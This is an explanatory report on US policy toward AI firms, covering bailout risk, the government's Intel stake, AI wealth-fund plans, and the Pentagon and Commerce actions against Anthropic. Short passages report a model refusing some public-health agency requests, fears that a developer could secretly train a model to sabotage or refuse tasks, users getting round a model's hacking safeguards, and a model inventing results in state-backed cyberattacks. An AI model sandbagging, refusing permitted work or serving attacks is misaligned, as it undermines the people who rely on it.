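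Friar corrected herself within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier labs and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

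OpenAI did want public help for the industry around it. Altman acknowledged that it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In a letter to the White House nine days before Friar's remark, the company had asked for the 35% tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. For a one-gigawatt campus with $28 billion of computing equipment, that credit would be worth $9.8 billion if all the equipment qualified. The correction was accurate about guarantees for OpenAI's own debts, but the company's wider requests would have moved a good part of its costs to taxpayers.

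Some public money has reached the companies that supply AI. Later that November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. A tax law from July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year of use. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting $28 billion of equipment cuts the first year's tax by up to $5.9 billion. The company pays more tax later, so the relief resembles an interest-free loan. It mainly helps profitable cloud companies, because a lab with no taxable profit has nothing to deduct the cost from. The government also became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel.

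### Why an expected rescue leads to more risk

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain why state-owned firms under socialism kept wasting money. A firm's budget constraint is hard if it must cover its costs or close, and soft if it expects someone else to pay for its losses. A firm with a soft constraint takes risks it would otherwise avoid.

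Suppose a lab wants to build a $100 billion data centre with $20 billion from shareholders and $80 billion from lenders. The site is equally likely to end up worth $140 billion or $40 billion. On average it is worth $90 billion, less than it costs, so nobody should build it. The figures below ignore ordinary interest.

| | Lenders expect no rescue | Lenders expect a full rescue |
| --- | --- | --- |
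| Repayment they ask for | $120 billion | $80 billion |
| What shareholders get on average for their $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Average cost to the public | None | $20 billion |
| Does the lab build? | No | Yes |

Without a rescue, lenders would recover only $40 billion half of the time, so they need $120 billion the other half to get their $80 billion back on average. That leaves too little for the shareholders. If lenders expect the government to make up any shortfall, they will accept $80 billion. Shareholders then gain $10 billion on average without needing a rescue themselves, while the public loses an average of $20 billion, leaving the country $10 billion worse off.

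Interest rates therefore give some idea of whether lenders expect a federal rescue. Lenders who were confident of one would be unlikely to charge 8.5% on the part of Anthropic's chip debt that Broadcom does not guarantee. The BIS data also suggest that lenders are not confident of a rescue, since AI-related borrowers pay no less than others.

### Labs and the banks of 2008

A rescue could still come even if faith in one is low now. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had private shareholders and a public purpose, and their bonds carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them. Investors still lent to them at rates close to the government's own. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. Sacks's refusal is similarly weak evidence of what a later president would do in a crisis.

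The big banks got help in 2008 because their failures could spread in days. They relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew, and other companies needed the banks to make payments. The government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September, and markets panicked. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80%. Many of the banks that had traded with AIG got their money in full, and AIG's shareholders lost nearly all their investment.

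A lab has no depositors, and its largest bills are spread over many years. It could go through bankruptcy while its models kept running, and most customers could switch to a competitor. The sums are also smaller relative to the economy. Aldasoro and colleagues put spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1% of American output in mid-2025, and found that AI-related loans were only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending. When earlier investment booms ended, economic growth slowed by just over one percentage point on average, which is painful but much milder than the 2008 downturn.

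Sacks's argument is weaker if all the labs get into trouble together. A sharp fall in demand for AI would hit OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, along with Oracle, Broadcom and the funds that lent to them. The other labs would then be unable to take over. That would be closer to the banking crisis, and would also hurt pension savers through the stock market.

Strategic status gives a government a different reason to rescue a lab. CFIUS would probably stop a Chinese company, and perhaps a Gulf fund, from buying a failed American lab, which leaves fewer bidders. The army and the intelligence agencies might also depend on the lab's models. Governments rescued two arms suppliers in 1971. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt over the cost of a new jet engine, and the British government nationalised its engine business, partly to protect military supplies. Rolls-Royce's shareholders lost their company.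 The American aircraft maker Lockheed, which needed that engine for its new airliner, got $250 million of federal loan guarantees after the Senate approved them by one vote, and its shareholders kept the company.

A lab's strategic status therefore makes it more likely that its models and staff would stay in use under American control if it failed. That status protects lenders and shareholders much less, because a government that wants the models can buy them in bankruptcy without taking on the lab's debts.

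## August 2025 to late 2026: the US government as shareholder

The US government has usually bought shares in companies only when they were about to fail. It took about 60% of General Motors in 2009 and had sold its entire stake by 2013. In August 2025 the government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, which was losing money but could still pay its bills. By November 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, and politicians and AI labs had proposed several ways to give the public shares in the labs.

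### What Intel gave and what it got

The Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS Act to build factories. It had also promised about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. Intel (2025) then announced that the government would use the remaining $8.9 billion to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at an average of $20.47 each, giving it 9.9% of the company.

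The deal had two parts, which Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the agreement sets out.

| | Factory grants | Secure Enclave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | $5.695 billion | $3.175 billion |
| Shares | 274.6 million | 158.7 million |
| Price per share | $20.74 | $20.00 |
| When the government gets the shares | At closing, on 27 August 2025 | As it makes the payments |

The Secure Enclave shares went into escrow, where a third party holds them until the government pays. If the programme ends before the government has paid everything, it gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. This applies even if the missing payments are the government's fault. If the government had never paid anything for Secure Enclave, it would still have received 79.4 million shares, worth about $4.6 billion at Intel's late-November 2026 price of $57.40.

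The government also got warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the chip factories, falls below 51% within five years. If that happened with Intel's shares at $57.40, the government would make about $9 billion at the expense of the other shareholders. The warrants therefore give Intel a strong reason not to break itself up, which it had reportedly considered.

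On paper, the government's stake in Intel is passive. The Commerce Department, which owns the shares, has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote its shares, nearly a tenth of the total, as Intel's board recommends, except on matters that would break the agreement or harm Intel's relationship with the government.

In return, the government gave up most of its conditions. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, Intel no longer has to share unexpected profits with the government or reach construction milestones to get the factory money. The limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries remain, as does the ban on spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks. If Intel breaks these rules, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

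President Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which is true in the sense that Congress had already set the money aside for Intel. But most of the $5.7 billion still depended on future work, because by late June 2025 Intel had claimed only about $850 million as earned but not yet paid. The government got its shares almost free if Intel would have done that work anyway; otherwise, it took several billion dollars that Congress had meant for factories and spent them on shares. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Harrell (2025) thinks it plausible that Intel could not have met its commitments, and he notes that the deal gives the public shares instead of a guarantee of new plants.

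The stake has been a very good investment. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) values all 433 million shares, including those that went into escrow, at close to $25 billion. The old profit-sharing rule could have brought in at most $5.9 billion. But the stake was worth $42 billion in July, and demand for AI chips explains much of the rise, so it would be a mistake to expect similar returns from other deals.

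### Pressure on the board

On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then offered to release the grants in exchange for about a tenth of the company. According to Intel's notes of a follow-up call, which WIRED reported and *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. He also suggested that a friendly administration could help Intel, for example in dealing with customers.

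The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The minutes are still good evidence of pressure, because Intel's staff wrote them months before anyone sued.

### Whether the law allows it

The CHIPS Act neither mentions nor forbids government shareholdings. Harrell thinks the government probably relies on a clause that lets the Commerce Department make contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. He calls this reading expansive but not implausible. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment, proposed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, that would have required companies to give the government shares or similar rights in return for grants. This is limited evidence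 that the Act rules out the Intel deal, since senators could oppose making shares compulsory without wanting to ban them.

Harrell expected few legal challenges as long as companies formally agreed to the deals. Intel did agree, but one of its shareholders, Richard Paisner, sued on the company's behalf. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that no law lets the government acquire Intel's shares, that the directors gave in to extortion, and that the voting agreement helps them keep their seats. He wants the court to cancel the government's shares. The Justice Department replies that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement.

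Paisner sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. A judge is due to hear it on 10 December. Experts interviewed for Rami and Griffin's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026) said a ruling that the Act gives no such power would also cast doubt on the government's other CHIPS Act stakes, including those in IBM and GlobalFoundries.

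### Forty companies and no single account

By July 2026 the administration had announced 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion, a third of it in Intel. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) put the number of companies at 40 in November. The government offered quite different things in return for its stakes.

| Company | What the government offered | What it got or was to get |
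| --- | --- | --- |
| MP Materials, which mines rare earths | $400 million, a minimum price for some of its output and a promise to buy its magnets | Shares and warrants for 15% |
| Nine quantum-computing companies | About $2 billion in grants | Shares, including about 1% of GlobalFoundries |
| Trilogy Metals, a Canadian mineral explorer | A deal that included approval of a road to its claims in Alaska | 10% |
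| US Steel | Permission for Japan's Nippon Steel to buy it | A golden share |

Anyone tracking this portfolio has to check at least four agencies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found no consolidated list, and the fullest public one comes from a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. Under federal budget rules, buying shares counts as spending, but there is little means of recording a later gain. The rise in the Intel stake to $42 billion therefore appeared in no budget document, and a loss wouldn't appear either. Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel for its 2008 bank rescue fund, but no similar bodies exist for the new stakes.

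The golden share in US Steel gives the government control but no share of the profits. Nippon Steel and US Steel agreed to it to win approval in June 2025 for Nippon's purchase, which CFIUS was reviewing as a foreign takeover. The government can veto plant closures, cuts to planned investment and a move abroad. That September, US Steel reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use the veto. The workers benefited, but the company had to keep running a plant it had considered uneconomic.

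The government took money from chip exports without owning a stake in the exporters. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. Lawyers objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, if the government got 25%. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to other countries. The tariff formally taxes an import, which avoids the constitutional problem. But export controls are supposed to protect national security. The payment does not reduce any danger the chips pose in China, and the government has little reason to restrict chips that are harmless there.

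### The planned sovereign wealth fund

In February 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a US sovereign wealth fund, and suggested it might buy the video app TikTok. Biden's aides had worked on a similar idea. A fund created by Congress would have had rules on where its money came from, what it could buy and what it had to publish. DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the administration built up its own portfolio to avoid such rules. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called the Intel stake "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". By early December 2026 Congress had still not created a fund.

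The United States also lacks the usual source of money for such a fund. Norway saves its oil revenue, whereas the US government spends more than it collects and would have to borrow. Borrowing to buy shares pays off only if the shares earn more than the interest, and taxpayers bear any loss. Acquiring shares through grants or as a condition of approval avoids new borrowing, which may be part of its appeal.

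### Half of the largest AI companies

On 1 June 2026 Sanders announced a bill for an American AI sovereign wealth fund. Large AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. For the government to own half, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the government for no money. Every existing shareholder's percentage stake would halve, so Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI would become 13.5%.

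The shares would carry votes, and the government would get equal representation on the boards. Sanders wants it to use this power to block decisions it considers harmful. He argues that AI companies built their models on the work of the whole population, so everyone should share in the wealth. At Anthropic, the bill would also have to override the founders' special voting share and the trust that generally elects most of the board. Calling the measure a tax matters legally, because the government must compensate owners for property it seizes but not for taxes it collects. The companies would surely argue in court that it was a seizure.

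At valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, a 50% stake in each would be worth a total of $1.375 trillion, or about $4,000 for each of the 340 million US residents. That is an upper limit, since investors would pay less for companies whose boards the government could deadlock.

### President Trump and OpenAI's 5%

Four days later Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the AI companies. He gave no figures but said he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing a donation of OpenAI shares for more than a year.

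In April, OpenAI had published its own proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in frontier labs and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. According to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), the talks were at an early stage, other AI developers might also be asked for 5%, and the plan might need an act of Congress. A household dividend would almost certainly need one, because federal agencies can't pay money out of the Treasury without an appropriation.

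At OpenAI's November valuation, the sum is simple:

5% × $1.25 trillion = $62.5 billion

$62.5 billion ÷ 340 million residents = about $184 each.

That assumes a buyer for every share at the full price, which is doubtful while OpenAI is unlisted. It is also a single payment. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each resident would get about $7 a year, and the fund would have to sell shares to do it, since OpenAI makes losses. Norway's fund, by contrast, holds more than $390,000 per citizen, as Zuckerman (2026) points out in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

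### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic announced its plan on 18 October 2026, a month before its stock-market listing. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholder approval. The board can add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% is worth $75 billion. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the board could already raise the fund's share to 7%, or $105 billion.

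The fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company, so the public has no vote in it and no right to a payment. Anthropic chose this structure over a standard charity so it could switch between forms of giving, but the same flexibility leaves outsiders little power to enforce the promise.

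OpenAI and Anthropic both present wealth-sharing as necessary because AI could disrupt people's work, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*. Elon Musk made a more direct promise of one SpaceX share for every child in America in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

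| Plan | Who would own the shares | Who would benefit | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's fund | The federal government, with votes and board seats | The public, through a state fund | Not enacted |
| OpenAI's 5% | The government or a public fund | Possibly households, through dividends | No transfer announced |
| Anthropic's fund | A company that Anthropic owns | People and causes that Anthropic chooses | Pledged, with nothing going to the state |
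| Musk's promise | Individual children | The same children | Due in 2027 |

Only Sanders's plan would clearly give the state a say in how a lab behaves. A dividend fund could hold non-voting shares and pass on the money. Anthropic's fund is closer to a corporate charity, though news reports mention it alongside government stakes.

### The case for public ownership

Support for government shareholdings crosses party lines. Sanders quickly backed the Intel deal, and some Republicans in Congress want to write such stakes into law. They argue that taxpayers who help pay for a company's growth should profit from it. That argument fits Intel, which had received billions in grants. It is harder to apply to the frontier labs, which raised most of their money from private investors, so Sanders instead cites the public's contribution to the training data.

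A tax on profits could also give the public a share. If a lab earns $100, the federal government takes $21 in corporate tax and leaves $79 for shareholders. A 5% stake has a claim on $3.95 of that, about as much as the government would collect by raising the tax rate from 21% to 25%. The tax would raise money from every profitable company and give the government no reason to prefer one lab over another. One advantage of shares is that they rise in value years before a lab makes a profit, so the public could gain even if the companies later moved their profits abroad.

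Another argument for government shareholdings is security. Laura Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, notes that the United States led the world in rare-earth magnets in the 1990s and now depends on China for them. In *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) defends shareholdings as a useful way to fill such gaps. But she considers the present deals legally doubtful and wants Congress to define when the government may take a stake and to ban conflicts of interest. Her argument is strongest for industries that private investors neglect, so it applies less well to frontier AI, which seldom lacks private investment.

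The remaining argument for a government stake is that it could give the public a voice in decisions. A contract can't easily specify in advance when a model is too dangerous to release, but a director who answers to the public could object at the time. A passive 5% stake would not provide this. Sanders's plan would, but its safety benefit depends on whether the officials on the board are more careful than the company, and an administration that wanted to beat China might push them to be less careful.

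### The case against it

DeHaven compares a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates to a referee with money on the game. The US government buys from the labs, investigates them and licenses their exports. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the government $6.25 billion if it held 5% of the company, and $62.5 billion if it held half. The smaller loss is less than a thousandth of annual federal spending, so on its own it probably would not influence officials much. Paying dividends to households could matter more, because it would give millions of voters a visible reason to oppose strict rules.

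Making the stake passive removes the government's votes but leaves its other powers. The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026) notes that the government is now Intel's regulator, grant-giver, defence customer and shareholder. Directors may try to keep officials happy by making decisions that hurt other shareholders. Shapiro's remark about customers suggests how this could work. In June 2026 Trump himself announced that Apple would work with Intel on chips. Nobody has shown that the government made Apple do it, but a rival chipmaker could reasonably wonder whether it was competing on equal terms.

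Klaassen objects that the new stakes are attempts to gain control and that the government has no plan for selling them. Her first objection fits US Steel better than Intel, where the government has to vote with the board. Her second applies to both companies. The 2008 bank rescue law set an end date, while Intel's agreement has allowed the government to sell since August 2026 but never requires it to.

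The labs' motives are also open to question. Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Patterson and Mallaby (2026), in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, mention Altman's stated aim of sharing AI's gains, but also say he may want Trump's goodwill or government contracts. Giving up 5% might be worthwhile for OpenAI if the government then lost money whenever the company did. New labs would suffer if the government held shares only in established ones, because it would profit from rules that kept newcomers out. A fund that owned a little of every AI company would avoid that bias, though it would still gain from rules that favoured the whole industry.

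Government stakes can also hurt companies that need to raise money. ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) explains that chip grants exist to offset the higher cost of building in America, where a factory costs 25% to 50% more over ten years than elsewhere. A company that has to give up shares for its grant has less reason to build there. Intel's share price has more than doubled since its deal, although ITIF expected the deal to make it more expensive for Intel to sell new shares. Investors seem to have valued the government's support. Other companies may still hesitate to accept a grant now that they know a later president can demand shares before paying it.

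## 2026: how the US government used procurement and export law on AI labs

The US government owned no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, but it could decide what federal agencies bought from them and what they provided to foreigners. Between February and June, it used both powers on Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company from military contracts in a dispute over two limits on the use of its models. The Commerce Department then required licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's most advanced models.

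### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's requests to Claude.

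In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

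The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic argued that a manufacturer knows best what its product cannot safely do. Anthropic's argument is stronger for weapons, where the main question was reliability, than for surveillance, where the company also objected to the use itself.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

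Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. Normally this affects only who gets a product first. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two limits. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract. That reply would have been much stronger if the existing model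 already did what the Pentagon wanted than if Anthropic had to retrain it. The government never invoked the Act, so no court considered the question.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between their Pentagon contracts and Anthropic, which rents much of its computing from them. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed such a ban.

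The formal decision came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What the two procurement laws allow

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. The laws define supply-chain risk in similar but not identical ways.

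| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Exclude the supplier from purchases of the computer products and services the law covers |
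| Main safeguard | A finding that milder measures would not work, explained to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which can come later in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

An exclusion under either law can cover subcontractors, which matters because much of the Pentagon's AI comes inside other companies' products. Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under the 2018 law. A supplier has 60 days to file one there (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both on 9 March.

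### Each side's case

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. In the lawsuit, Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to refuse tasks or do them badly.

The government could point to three incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits.

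Anthropic replied that the health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that it had helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new version before using it.

Those tests may not be enough, because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour. A buyer therefore has to trust the developer to some extent. Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other lab's, so its case depended on whether it had good reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

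### Two courts, opposite answers

Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that it should have given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that the 2010 law applies to covert acts, not open disagreements over a contract. The Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the milder measures it had considered. Its own rules required the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael had done it.

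Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

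The judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas read it as skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering only hostile and deceptive acts. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for treating openly agreed licence terms like sabotage.

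The wording helps explain the opposite results. "Any person" fits an American company better than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is milder than "subvert". Still, Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Software licences usually limit what the buyer may do, so on the majority's reading a great many suppliers could count as a risk. Anthropic makes a similar point in its 13 October request for a rehearing, where it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

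That request was still pending in mid-November, the latest date with a public record of its status. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies may still use Claude, as may defence contractors in their other work. MeriTalk described this division after the first rulings in the spring.

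The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic was more worried about its other customers. Over a hundred businesses asked what the designation meant for them, and the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Lin's order blocked the broadest measures within a month, so the continued growth in Anthropic's revenue does not show that the fear was exaggerated.

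Government agencies kept working with Anthropic even while officials were treating it as a danger. By April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, the company's most capable model. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its products. Or they may have considered Mythos too useful to give up.

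### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export law covered closed AI models on paper more than a year before the government used it on one. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting chip exports, it created a control category for the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. To do that much calculation, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would need about 145 days:

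10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under US arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. It promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but did not issue one. Older export controls still covered chips, but model weights no longer had their own category, which made the government's next step harder to justify legally.

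### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow without one. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world.

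Under US export law, a foreign person can be someone living legally in the United States. A German engineer in California on a temporary work visa counts, but one with permanent residence does not. Anthropic would therefore have had to check the immigration status of every user, including the staff of its American business customers, and neither a billing address nor an internet address shows immigration status. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone, and businesses that had built them into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

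A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 1 July, nineteen days after the first letter, Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards.

The government reportedly acted because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, giving users access to its full hacking ability. This ability posed a real danger. A preview version of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In 2025, Chinese state hackers had used an earlier Claude model for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded, but the model invented some results, so the hackers had to check them.

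Even so, a rule based on nationality was poorly suited to this danger, because anyone, including an American criminal, can use a trick that gets round a model's safeguards. The letter removed that risk only because Anthropic could not apply the rule as written, so it withdrew the models from Americans too.

Critics objected most strongly to the lack of published criteria. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order an arbitrary form of licensing that the government had invented after the release. It also suggested that the administration feared the model less than it wanted to hurt a company it was already fighting. Lin later found retaliation in the Pentagon dispute, which makes that suspicion reasonable. But two weeks after the letter, the administration also restricted a new model from OpenAI, a company it had no such dispute with. This suggests that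 security was at least part of the motive in June.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

American export rules cover sending an item abroad and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends questions to a data centre and receives answers, but gets neither the weights nor the source code. The Commerce Department had generally not treated foreign use of American online software as an export, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that it had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model.

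The deemed-export argument is that a model's answers might contain controlled technology, such as working code for a cyberattack, so giving a foreigner access to the model releases whatever it can produce. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this reading is strained because the answers do not exist until someone asks for them. The department has also said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The department could instead have put the models in a control category, but the category for weights had ended with the Diffusion Rule.

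The government's position makes more sense as policy than as a reading of the rules. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, an attacker with an account could do about as much harm as one with the weights. Courts had little opportunity to decide whether the rules cover remote use, because Anthropic complied with the letter and access soon returned. Congress could settle the question by extending export law to remote use.

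### The failed encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had tried to control powerful software before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies generally exported weaker versions. Web browsers for foreign customers typically used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying keys on a network of ordinary computers.

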